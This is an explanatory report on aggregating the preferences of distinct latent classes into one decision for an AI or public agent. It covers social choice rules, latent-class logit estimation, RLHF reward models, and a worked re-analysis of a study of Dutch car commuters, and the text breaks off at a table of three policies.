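# Aggregating Distinct Preference Classes into One Decision-Making Agent for Society

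## One agent deciding for people who disagree

Preference aggregation means turning what many people want into one decision for all of them. Committees and electorates do this, and so does an official who picks a policy after reading a survey. It is hard when people fall into groups with opposed wishes. Suppose a region can pay for only one road policy this year. One group, with two thirds of the residents, wants shorter journeys. A second group wants fewer injuries, and a third group wants the lowest possible tax bill. A single agent, such as a minister, a public body or an AI system, has to choose one policy for everybody and must decide whether the majority should simply get its way.

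Social choice theory studies such problems. Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, founded the field, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. This report repeatedly uses a few terms from social choice theory and from the statistics of choice.

An *option* is one of the courses of action open to the agent, which must choose exactly one. A *utility* is a number for how much a person or group values an option. Researchers can't observe utilities directly, so they estimate them from people's choices. A utility therefore summarizes which options someone tends to choose over others and doesn't measure happiness. A *latent class* is a group of people with similar preferences. No record shows who belongs to it, so statisticians have to infer membership from the pattern of people's choices. The *class share* is the estimated fraction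 of the population that belongs to the class.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the preferences of several people or classes into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it formally as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible combination of votes. Even with three voters and two options, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, because the voters can vote in eight different combinations and each combination can lead to a win for either option or to a tie. Most of these rules are absurd, such as the one that always picks the option the majority rejected, but several are sensible, and the sensible ones can produce different outcomes from the same votes.

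### The same preferences, three different decisions

Here are invented utilities for the three groups in the region.

| Class (share) | Widen the motorway | Rebuild dangerous junctions | Resurface existing roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time (4/6) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Safety (1/6) | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Low tax (1/6) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In a majority vote, everyone votes for their favourite option, and the motorway wins with two thirds of the votes. The *weighted sum* multiplies each class's utility for an option by the class's share and adds the results. That gives the motorway (4×6 + 0 + 0)/6 = 4, the junctions (4×5 + 9 + 1)/6 = 5 and resurfacing 3, so the agent rebuilds the junctions. The *max-min rule* picks the option whose lowest utility for any class is highest. The lowest utility is 0 for the motorway, 1 for the junctions and 3 for resurfacing, so the agent resurfaces the roads.

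Majority voting and adding up utility select different options here because the classes have different amounts at stake. Majority rule maximises total utility if every voter stands to gain or lose the same amount. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that when stakes differ, total utility is maximised by a weighted vote in which each person's weight is proportional to their stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents both results. If six residents, in the proportions shown in the table, choose between the motorway and the junctions, four gain 1 each from the motorway, and the other two gain 9 and 1 from the junctions. The motorway wins the vote by four to two, although the junctions would produce a total utility of 10 and the motorway only 4.

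The max-min rule does not depend on each class's share of the population. It would give the low-tax class the same protection if that class were one resident in a thousand, so the outcome depends a good deal on how the analyst divides residents into classes. A finer division may reveal a small group that does worse than any of the three above.

Two of the three rules, the weighted sum and the max-min rule, assume that a 9 in one class means the same as a 9 in another. Dividing all the safety class's numbers by four leaves its ranking of the options and every ballot unchanged, but the weighted sum now favours the motorway (4 against about 3.9) and the max-min rule now favours the junctions. Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. The economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks policies by social welfare may be justified in using more than rankings,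 including measurements of welfare that are comparable between people. Much of the dispute over aggregation rules goes back to that disagreement.

### Describing, choosing a rule, having authority

An agent that decides for a society needs a description of how people's preferences differ, a rule for combining them, and the right to impose the result. Discussions of AI and public preferences tend to treat these as one task, but achieving one does not guarantee the others.

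Statistical methods can describe how people's preferences differ. For example, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used people's preferences among ethical attributes of AI systems to compare models with different numbers of latent classes, and settled on four classes. A designer can learn from such a study that the public is divided, and roughly along which lines, but not which principles to build in.

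Even describing society's views involves choices that are hard to call technical. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divided the design of an AI that follows society's views into questions of standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). A self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers gives no standing to everyone else who breathes its exhaust. On measurement, Baum imagined an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving and her answers to a questionnaire both have some claim to be her real view, but a car would learn to speed from the first and to save energy from the second.

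Choosing the rule is a moral decision that more data will not settle. Every utility in the table above is known, yet different rules still lead to three different policies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, proposed that developers use social choice theory to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argued that relying on people's preferences in place of a moral theory only moves the moral questions into the choice of procedure, where they are less visible.

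They seem to me to be right about that, 

and the obvious way out does not work. An agent could ask the residents which rule they favour, but then it would have their answers to combine, and would need a rule for that. Seth Baum pointed to the history of the franchise: women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Somebody has to fix the starting procedure, and for an AI that somebody is the designer, who cannot "let the AI figure it out".

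Authority is a separate question. Collective political decisions are meant to bind every member of the group, including those who lost. Philosophers distinguish the reasons for using a procedure from the reasons anyone has to obey its results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* notes that one can exist without the other. A resident might accept that the weighted sum is the best rule available and still deny that a computer running it may raise her taxes. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021), which applied latent classes to an imagined AI policy-maker, assumes that its AI systems are in charge. That is reasonable for a proof of concept, but it doesn't answer the resident's objection.

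### Why AI brought the question back

Two developments prompted new work on this old subject. One was an unusually large survey, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website, opened in June 2016, asked visitors which of two groups of characters a self-driving car should spare when it was about to kill one of them. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

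For each factor, the researchers estimated how much it changed the chance that visitors would spare a character, averaging over everything else in the scene. Being young rather than old raised that chance by 49 percentage points. They then grouped the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents by average preferences into three clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Because the clusters are based on national averages, they should not be read as latent classes. People in the same country may disagree completely, and the clusters don't show how many people hold each view.

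The survey has a weakness as a description of public opinion because its respondents chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers against treating it as the final word. They also said that public opinion does not settle policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data, for sparing the young. The researchers concluded that a government following the commission's rule will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices a child, not that the commission should change the rule.

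The other development is the way companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

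The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to fit the scores, gives the probability that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* as 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where *r* is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap gives a more lopsided split. If two thirds of the comparisons favour *y*, the fitted gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether every annotator picks *y* two times in three or two thirds of the annotators always pick *y* and the rest always pick *z*. The single score therefore hides whether the split comes from noise in each annotator's choices or from disagreement between two classes of people.

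*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field starting from the point that standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as errors around a shared truth. When people really do disagree, fitting the reward model in effect applies a voting rule that nobody has stated. Under ideal conditions (unlimited comparisons, and a reward model free to give any response any score), the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an option points for every alternative ranked below it. Many developers first replace each split among annotators with the majority's verdict, which changes the voting rule so that the scores rank responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

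### What it means for the largest class to dominate

The common worry about all such schemes is that the biggest group will dominate. That worry can mean at least three things, which require different evidence and are not equally troubling.

It may mean only that the largest class gets its way more often than any other class. The journey-time class contains two thirds of the people, so it will do so under almost any rule that counts people. This would happen even under a random ballot, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preference. Over thirty road decisions on which the three classes all want different things, a random ballot would on average give the journey-time class twenty decisions and the other two classes five each, which few people would call oppressive.

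A stronger charge is that the largest class wins more often than its share of the population warrants. If it won twenty-four of the thirty decisions, it would have 80 percent of the wins with 67 percent of the people. People can dispute this benchmark, because a believer in majority rule thinks that two thirds of the votes warrant winning every time. Using population share at least makes the charge testable, provided that one excludes decisions on which all classes agree and considers how much each decision matters to each class. A small group can also have influence out of proportion to its size. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and Seth Baum cites it as a case in which a "vocal minority" of persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

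The last possibility is that the largest class always wins. Majority voting produces this result whenever the same majority votes together on every question, even if it is only 51 percent of voters. In most electorates, majorities shift between issues, so people who lose on one issue win on another. Where majorities do not shift, the losers form what political theorists call a persistent minority, which Su (2019), in a thesis on democratic legitimacy, defined as a stable group that is continuously outvoted. Abizadeh argued in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that such cases put majority rule in conflict with political equality, a core commitment of democracy. Members of a persistent minority have one vote each like everybody else, but they lack the power that comes with numbers, and this inequality is left out of any theory that considers only votes.

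Even when annotators' judgements stay the same, a single training setting can determine whether a model gives the majority's preferred response in proportion to its support or almost every time. Suppose that a language model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, and that two thirds of annotators prefer the first. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, the trained model will give the first response 2^β times as often as the second, where β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. At β = 1, the majority's response appears two thirds of the time. At β = 5, it appears 97 percent of the time, and at β = 10, the minority's response appears only about once in a thousand answers.

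## How latent-class models find preference groups

The table of road policies listed each class's utilities and its share of the population. A real agent would have to infer the classes, along with their utilities and shares, from a record of choices, perhaps from a survey in which residents repeatedly picked one of two roads. Economists and transport researchers have a standard method for this, which starts from a theory of how one person chooses.

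### Utility, noise and the logit formula

Random utility theory splits the utility of an option into a systematic part, V, which depends on features that the researcher can observe, and random noise. The noise covers everything else, including moods, slips and considerations that the survey left out. For a road, the systematic part might be

V = a × (minutes saved) − b × (injuries per year)

where the *coefficients* a and b are the weights that a person gives to time and to safety. The person picks the option with the highest total utility, noise included, so the researcher can predict only how probable each choice is. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing option i out of J options is given by the *logit formula*:

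P(i) = e^V(i) / [e^V(1) + e^V(2) + … + e^V(J)]

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that AI developers use to fit reward models. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.06, and one road saves 20 minutes more than another but causes ten more injuries a year. The faster road's utility is higher by 0.1 × 20 − 0.06 × 10 = 1.4, so the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80 percent. Researchers estimate the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

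### Adding the classes

A plain logit model gives everybody the same coefficients. A latent-class model gives each class its own, and the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses option i is the average of the class probabilities, weighted by the class shares s:

P(i) = s₁P₁(i) + s₂P₂(i) + … + s_C P_C(i)

Suppose the coefficients above describe a journey-time class that makes up 70 percent of residents. The other 30 percent form a safety class with a = 0.02 and b = 0.18. For them, the faster road's utility is 1.4 lower than the slower road's, so they choose it 20 percent of the time. Across the population, the probability of choosing the faster road is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent.

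A one-class logit could also produce 62 percent, by treating all residents as leaning slightly towards the faster road. No such resident exists, and the error shows when the options change. Suppose planners add a second safe road, identical to the first. A plain logit keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options fixed regardless of the other options, so the faster road's predicted share drops from 62 to 45 percent. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, treat this restriction as the plain logit's most notable shortcoming. With two classes, the predicted share drops only to 50 percent. The right answer is presumably close to 62 percent, since the duplicate offers residents nothing new. The classes remove only part of the error because the restriction still holds inside each class.

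### Why repeated choices reveal membership

If each resident makes only one choice, a population of two classes and a population of identical waverers can look exactly the same. Repeated choices separate them. The probability of one person's whole sequence of T choices, the *likelihood* for that person, is

L = s₁ × P₁(choice 1) × … × P₁(choice T) + s₂ × P₂(choice 1) × … × P₂(choice T) + …

with one such term for each class. The choices are multiplied within a class, and the classes are added up only at the end, because a person stays in the same class throughout. If residents face the choice above three times, the two-class model predicts that 36 percent will pick the faster road every time and 16 percent the safer one. Identical waverers would do so only 24 and 5 percent of the time. The surplus of consistent people is the evidence for classes.

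Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within a class, each person's answers are independent of one another. Greene and Hensher concede that this is "a possibly strong assumption" when the same person answers a series of questions and may tire or fall into a habit.

The same products can be used to work out which class a person probably belongs to. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person belongs to a class is the class's share times the probability that a member would have made that person's choices, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. The table follows one resident through three choices, using the coefficients above.

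| What she chose | Probability in the journey-time class | Probability in the safety class | Chance that she is in the safety class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 30% |
| The safer road, when the other saved 20 minutes with 10 more injuries | 0.20 | 0.80 | 63% |
| The safer road, when the other saved 10 minutes with 10 more injuries | 0.40 | 0.83 | 78% |
| The faster road, when it saved 20 minutes with no more injuries | 0.88 | 0.60 | 71% |

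The safety class scores 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.60 = 0.120 and the journey-time class scores 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.049. The first score is 71 percent of the total, so she has a 71 percent probability of belonging to the safety class. The third choice changes this probability only slightly because both classes prefer a faster road that is no more dangerous. Three choices leave plenty of doubt, but if she had faced the first choice sixteen times and taken the safer road in eleven of them, the probability would exceed 99.9 percent.

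### Expectation-maximization

That calculation took the coefficients and shares as known. Researchers begin without them, and they cannot fit a class's coefficients until they have some idea of who belongs to it. *Expectation-maximization* gets round this by alternating between the two problems. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, sets out the steps for logit models:

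1. Guess the coefficients and shares. Train starts with equal shares, splits the sample into as many parts as there are classes, and fits a logit to each part. The guesses have to differ, because identical classes would get identical updates for ever.
2. Compute each person's membership probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the table.
3. Set each class share to the average of its membership probabilities over the whole sample.
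4. Fit a separate logit for each class to everybody's choices, weighting people by their membership probabilities. The resident in the table counts as 0.71 of a person for the safety class and 0.29 for the journey-time class.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they hardly change.

The procedure never places anyone wholly in one class. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different one would fit better. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points. Each run takes little computing time. In 2008, Train used standard software to fit 20 classes to nearly 10,000 choices in less than half an hour.

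### How many classes?

Researchers must set the number of classes before fitting a model, so they fit models with one, two, three or more classes and compare them. They measure fit by the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the recorded choices. It is negative, and values nearer zero mean a better fit. An extra class can only improve the best possible fit, so choosing by log-likelihood alone would always lead to more classes. The usual statistical test for surplus coefficients, which sets them to zero and checks how much worse the fit becomes, doesn't work either. As Greene and Hensher point out, setting all of a class's coefficients to zero doesn't remove the class but makes its members choose at random.

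The common remedy is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges a model for its size:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, n the number of observations and ln(L) the log-likelihood. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred, but researchers sometimes choose another. When Martinho and colleagues fitted models to the choices of Dutch car commuters, the BIC fell from 1,479 with one class to 1,400, 1,370 and 1,361 with two, three and four. By this criterion, the best model had at least four classes. They kept three because they judged that four would be too many to interpret meaningfully and that the fourth improved the fit too little. However, the second, third and fourth classes improved the log-likelihood by 8.5, 5.2 and 3.7 percent of its one-class value, a steady decline that gave no clear point at which to stop adding classes.

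Interpretability is a good reason to use few classes when people have to read the results or check what an agent does with them. It is a weaker reason to believe that society contains three groups, and a computer could handle thirty. The number of classes depends partly on a judgement about the audience, so the decisions of an agent that decides class by class also depend on that judgement.

### Groups, or slices of a continuum?

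People may not fall into groups. The weight that residents give to safety, for example, could vary smoothly from almost nothing to a great deal. The *mixed logit* model allows for this by giving each person their own coefficients, drawn from a continuous distribution whose centre and spread the researcher estimates. The probability of a choice is the logit formula averaged over that distribution. This average rarely has an exact formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing many sets of coefficients at random and averaging the probabilities they produce.

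Greene and Hensher compared the approaches on a survey of 274 New Zealand car drivers, each of whom chose sixteen times between three hypothetical roads that differed in travel time, cost and tailgating. The plain logit, which assumes that all drivers have the same preferences, had a log-likelihood of −4,095. The two models that let preferences differ fit far better, with −3,595 for the mixed logit and −3,533 for a model with three latent classes. On two-lane roads, the three classes would pay about NZ$1.30, NZ$3.40 and NZ$7.30 to save an hour.

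Greene and Hensher called the comparison between the two richer models inconclusive. Their mixed logit was at a disadvantage because it let people differ only in how they valued travel time, whereas the latent classes could differ on everything. Their predictions also differed. If travel time on the two-lane road rose by half, the mixed logit predicted that the road's share of choices would fall by 9.3 percentage points, while the latent-class model predicted a fall of only 3.0. That difference would matter much more to a planner than the small gap in fit.

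A latent-class program returns as many classes as the researcher asks for, whether or not the population has any natural divisions. This is an old problem in related fields. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) noted that researchers who sort people by how they develop over time often want to treat the classes as real subpopulations, although the method's proponents had recommended it largely as a way to approximate continuous differences. Lubke and Neale drew attention to the fact that, for continuous measurements such as test scores, a model with K classes and a model with K − 1 continuous factors imply the same correlations, so researchers cannot tell from the correlations which one produced the data. That result does not carry over directly to choices between options, but researchers who study choices face the same temptation to give every class a name and a character.

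The standard reply is that the classes can be useful without being real. Train explains that a model with enough classes can approximate any distribution of preferences as closely as one likes, and he treats the latent-class model as a mixed logit with a discrete distribution. The model in *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* is a compromise that keeps the classes but lets preferences vary continuously within each class. Researchers who advise on policy tend to like classes because they are easier to explain and act on. Torres Lahoz, Pereira and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine Learning*, a study of car-sharing subscriptions in Copenhagen.

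The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict choices. It also works well enough for an agent that uses the weighted sum, since dividing a continuum more finely brings the sum closer to the true population average. It fails for any rule that gives a class standing of its own, such as the max-min rule. If preferences are continuous, a larger survey will support more and narrower classes, and the worst-off class will tend to be more extreme. The agent's decision could then change because the survey grew, even if nobody's preferences changed.

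### Two applications from 2025

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports a survey of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person made eleven choices between two imaginary AI systems used for medical care, bank loans or teaching. Each system's description listed four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or sustainability. In a plain logit model, privacy ranked first, with a coefficient of 0.23 relative to solidarity, the least valued principle. The four-class model shows that this average describes few people.

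| Class (the researchers' label) | Share | Strongest preference | Coefficient for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility (0.10) | 0.01 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness (0.59) | 0.24 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy (1.57) | 1.57 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (2.08) | 0.67 |

By the logit formula, a member of the privacy-centric class would have an 83 percent chance of choosing a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity, compared with about 50 percent for a member of the largest class.

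The researchers suggest that the disengaged class may trust institutions to oversee AI and so see no need to weigh the principles one by one. The data are equally consistent with people clicking through the survey without much thought. Careless answers also produce coefficients near zero, because the size of a coefficient reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. An agent that took this class as permission from half the public to do what it likes could be badly wrong. The class's 47 percent share also depends on the mix of countries in the sample. A quarter of the participants were Chinese, and they were more likely than the others to be in this class.

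The researchers chose four classes because the BIC was higher with three and with five. The published figures imply that they counted the 9,119 choices as the observations. On that basis, a fifth class, with its twelve extra parameters, had to raise the log-likelihood by about 55 to lower the BIC. Counting the 829 people instead would have reduced the required increase to about 40.

The study does not settle the argument about continua. Its mixed logit fitted worse than the plain logit, with a BIC of 12,554 against 12,403, while the four-class model reached 12,148. But the mixed logit also had a worse log-likelihood than the plain logit. A mixed logit with freely estimated averages and spreads cannot do worse at its best fit, because it becomes a plain logit when the spreads are zero. The result points to a problem with how the researchers specified or estimated the model, and they describe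 it as unreliable.

In a second application, from computer science, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) looked for groups whose preferences an AI system could state in terms of human values. Their paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used an older Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The method learns neural networks, shared by all travellers, that score each route on three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort). At the same time, it learns how much weight each cluster of travellers gives to those values. A variant of expectation-maximization assigns each traveller wholly to the cluster that best matches their choices, updates the networks and weights jointly, and repeats. An outer loop randomly changes promising solutions to make the search less likely to get stuck.

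The model matched an average of 80.7 percent of a traveller's choices with one cluster and 84.5 percent with three. Of the three clusters, the largest, about 262 people, put nearly all its weight on comfort, while about 88 people cared mainly about time and about 38 mainly about cost. The researchers' index, which is higher when clusters match their members and differ from each other, was highest with two clusters. They chose three because two matched the travellers' choices hardly better than one. Martinho and colleagues made the same kind of judgement, but in the opposite direction.

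The clusters differed in trip purpose, even though the method had no information about why people were travelling. In the time-focused cluster, 23 percent were on business trips, compared with 9 percent of all travellers, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost-focused cluster as in the sample. This supports the clusters, because groups that came purely from noise would be unlikely to line up with trip purposes in this way.

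As a baseline, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a single network for all 388 travellers without requiring it to use the three values, and it matched about 96 percent of the travellers' choices. Some of that accuracy may be overfitting. Still, it suggests that many of the one-cluster model's errors came from its rigid formula for combining time, cost and comfort, and that the travellers may have disagreed with each other less than the three clusters imply.

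## A worked case: three classes of Dutch car commuters

Martinho and colleagues estimated three latent classes from the answers of Dutch car commuters. They went further than the other studies of latent classes by having an imaginary AI policy-maker add up the classes' utilities to choose between road policies. Their sample was small, but they published enough figures for a reader to trace the AI's decisions back to the classes.

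### The survey

The answers came from an earlier experiment in which Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018, *Taboo trade-off aversion*) asked 99 people who drove to work at least three times a week whether they would support a national road investment scheme. Each version of the scheme raised or lowered four things: the yearly tax on owning a car (by €300), travel time per working day (by 20 minutes), serious injuries on Dutch roads (by 100 a year) and deaths (by 5 a year). Every respondent judged all 16 possible combinations, which gave 1,584 choices.

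Opposing a policy meant keeping things as they were. Respondents never chose between two policies, so any claim that a class prefers one policy to another comes from the model.

Chorus and colleagues studied whether people resist trading lives for money or time, which psychologists call a taboo trade-off. They were not trying to learn what the Dutch want from transport policy, and their sample would be a poor guide to it. The 99 respondents were all regular drivers from a market-research panel, and 63 were men. In Seth Baum's terms, only car commuters had standing in the survey, although road policies also injure pedestrians and cyclists.

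Martinho and colleagues treat the weights that each class gives to the four measures as its moral preferences. That reading is generous, because the questionnaire described the tax as falling on "each car owner including yourself" and described the travel time in the same way. A vote for a tax cut may therefore express a view about what is right or a wish to save €300.

### Three classes, one of them very small

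The table shows the estimated coefficients without their minus signs. Each is the utility a member gains when a policy lowers the measure, or loses when it raises the measure.

| Class (the researchers' label) | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths | Constant for opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 | −0.52 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
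| Efficient | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.24 |

The last column gives the utility of the status quo. If a policy changed none of the four measures, members of the largest class would oppose it 82 percent of the time and members of the middle-sized class 78 percent. The smallest class has no clear leaning.

In the smallest class, the tax coefficient is larger than the other three combined, so the model implies that shorter journeys, fewer injuries and fewer deaths together would not make up for a tax rise. Martinho and colleagues conclude that members of this class care only about tax, because only the tax coefficient is statistically significant. But the class contains only about 14 people (14 percent of 99), so the other coefficients are very uncertain. The coefficient for deaths has a standard error of 0.30, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 1.1, and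 at the upper end these drivers would care a good deal about deaths.

Ninety-nine respondents is a small sample for this kind of model. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A*, a latent-class study of 57 patients with a rare disease, lists its sample size as a limitation and notes that most studies of other conditions have more than 300 respondents.

The choice of three classes is also open to question, since the BIC favoured at least four. Martinho and colleagues counted an improvement in the log-likelihood as substantial only if it exceeded 4 percent, and the fourth class fell just short. The BIC favoured four classes over three by about 9 points when each choice counted as an observation, and would favour four by about 25 if each person did.

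*People's preferences for self‐management support*, a health study, points out that no rule settles such cases. Researchers often decide based on what they want to learn. In *How do transportation professionals perceive the impacts of AI applications in transportation?* (2024), the BIC supported three or four classes. The researchers chose four because they wanted the classes to reflect attitudes to AI ethics and equity, which played no real part in the three-class solution.

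A bigger doubt is whether these commuters form classes at all. Chorus and colleagues had already fitted a mixed logit, in which preferences vary continuously from person to person, to the same 1,584 choices. It reached a log-likelihood of −585.6 with 10 parameters, compared with −622.1 with 17 for the three-class model and −595.8 with 23 for the four-class model. Because the continuous model fits better with fewer parameters, the three classes are probably best understood as divisions of a continuum. They can still illustrate how a rule for combining classes works, but they are weak evidence that Dutch drivers come in three kinds.

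### A one-class AI against a three-class AI

Martinho and colleagues then compared two imaginary AI systems. The first used a plain logit model with a single set of coefficients for everyone. The second used the three classes and scored each policy by the weighted sum. This sum comes from a theory about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, but it uses class shares in place of degrees of belief. They therefore call the first AI "morally certain" and the second "morally uncertain".

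The two systems ranked the 16 policies in the same order. To look for disagreements, the researchers generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, letting each measure take any value between its two extremes. The systems chose different policies in 85 pairs, or 1.7 percent.

In the researchers' plot of those 85 pairs, the two policies differ in utility by no more than about 0.2 under either system, while the utilities of the random policies range from roughly −5 to 5. A difference of 0.2 is equivalent to about €50 a year in car tax.

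The two systems agree closely because each class's utility is a sum of coefficients multiplied by changes, and a weighted sum of such sums has the same form. The three-class AI therefore ends up with one coefficient per measure, just like the one-class system. For injuries, that coefficient is about 0.14 × 0.21 + 0.65 × 1.92 + 0.22 × 0.75 = 1.44. The two systems are easier to compare when their coefficients are converted into money, by calculating how much extra yearly tax would exactly cancel out each benefit. The one-class coefficients come from the first author's doctoral thesis, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

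| | 20 minutes less travel a day | 100 fewer serious injuries a year | 5 fewer deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest class | €10 | €20 | €70 |
| Largest class | €100 | €600 | €440 |
| Middle-sized class | €510 | €220 | €110 |
| One-class AI | €160 | €340 | €240 |
| Three-class AI | €150 | €360 | €270 |

Before rounding, the middle-sized class values the time saving about 36 times as highly as the smallest class does, yet the two AIs hardly differ. The three-class AI puts a little more weight on safety and a little less on time. This fits the three disagreements that Martinho and colleagues describe in detail. In each, the one-class AI picked a policy with shorter journeys, and the three-class AI picked a safer one that was slower, more expensive or both.

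So the test compares two ways of averaging the same people's preferences. It can't show how much the differences between the classes matter, because both systems average across the classes before choosing. A rule that treats each class separately, such as the max-min rule, might have led to very different choices from the same estimates.

Martinho and colleagues interpret their result more hopefully. They concede that 85 is not a large number but take it as a hint that moral uncertainty matters for AI. They see no clear-cut answer to which AI should prevail when the two disagree, but they generally prefer the three-class AI as a compromise between ignoring moral differences and trying to represent every individual. They argue that a few classes describe the choices better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and avoid the heavy computation that individual-level models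 need. They also expect a model of every individual to be statistically worse than one with a handful of classes.

The argument about fit supports the three-class model as a description of commuters. It doesn't show that the weighted sum is the right way to decide for them, since any other rule could use the same three classes. The mixed logit weakens the argument about simplicity, because it allows for differences between all individuals with fewer parameters than the three classes need. Computing time hardly matters for an agent planning a national road programme, though it does for a car that must react in a split second.

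### Which class gets its way

How often each class gets the policy it prefers is a better measure of what the classes contribute. Martinho and colleagues did not count this, so the counts below are a new calculation from their published table of utilities. The 16 policies form 120 pairs. For each pair, the calculation assumes that a class prefers the policy with the higher utility and that the three-class AI chooses the one with the higher weighted sum.

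| Who disagrees | Pairs | Pairs in which the AI chooses what the lone class prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 74 | |
| The smallest class, against the other two | 13 | 0 |
| The middle-sized class, against the other two | 18 | 0 |
| The largest class, against the other two | 15 | 5 |

The count of 74 unanimous pairs overstates how much the commuters agree. In 65 of them, one policy is at least as good as the other on all four measures, and every class prefers less tax, less travel, fewer injuries and fewer deaths. The 55 pairs outside this group involve a trade-off, and the classes agree on only nine of those. Martinho and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the rankings and remarked that real policies usually involve trade-offs.

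Whenever the smallest or the middle-sized class disagrees with both other classes, it loses. For the smallest class, this includes seven pairs of policies in which it prefers the one that cuts tax and the others prefer the one that raises it. Policy 9, for example, lowers tax and injuries but brings longer journeys and more deaths, whereas policy 6 raises tax and improves everything else. The smallest class prefers policy 9 by 3.76, while the other two prefer policy 6 by 1.54 and 2.12. After weighting by class share, policy 6 still wins comfortably.

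The largest class contains nearly two thirds of the commuters, yet it loses ten of the fifteen policy pairs on which it disagrees with both other classes. It would win all fifteen in a majority vote, but in those ten pairs the two smaller classes have much stronger preferences in the model. For example, both smaller classes prefer policy 2, which lowers tax, travel time and injuries but allows more deaths, to policy 6. The largest class prefers policy 6 by only 0.89, while the smallest class prefers policy 2 by 4.00 and the middle-sized class by 1.32.

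The AI's choice matches the largest class's preference in 36 of the 46 contested pairs, the smallest class's in 28 and the middle-sized class's in 23. The smallest class does better than the middle-sized one because it agrees with the largest class more often.

These counts conflict with a table in the article that uses Kendall's tau to report how closely the rankings match. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The table gives 0.969 for the three-class AI and the largest class, which would mean only about two disagreements in 120 pairs, and 0.833 for the one-class AI and the same class. The two figures can't both be right, because the two AIs rank the policies identically and so must match any class equally well.

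Recalculated from the rankings, the three-class AI's correlation is about 0.83 with the largest class, 0.70 with the smallest and 0.62 with the middle-sized one. Correlating the utilities instead gives the published 0.969, so the table probably mixes two measures. The correlations between the classes, which the article reports separately, agree with the recalculation.

### Policies 7, 11 and 12

Three of the 16 policies divide the classes in a way that brings out the differences between aggregation rules.

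| | Policy 7 | Policy 11 | Policy 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car tax per year | €300 more | €300 less | €300 less |
| Travel time per working day | 20 minutes more | 20 minutes less | 20 minutes more |
| Serious injuries per year | 100 fewer | 100 more | 100 fewer |
| Deaths per year | 5 fewer | 5 fewer | 5 fewer |
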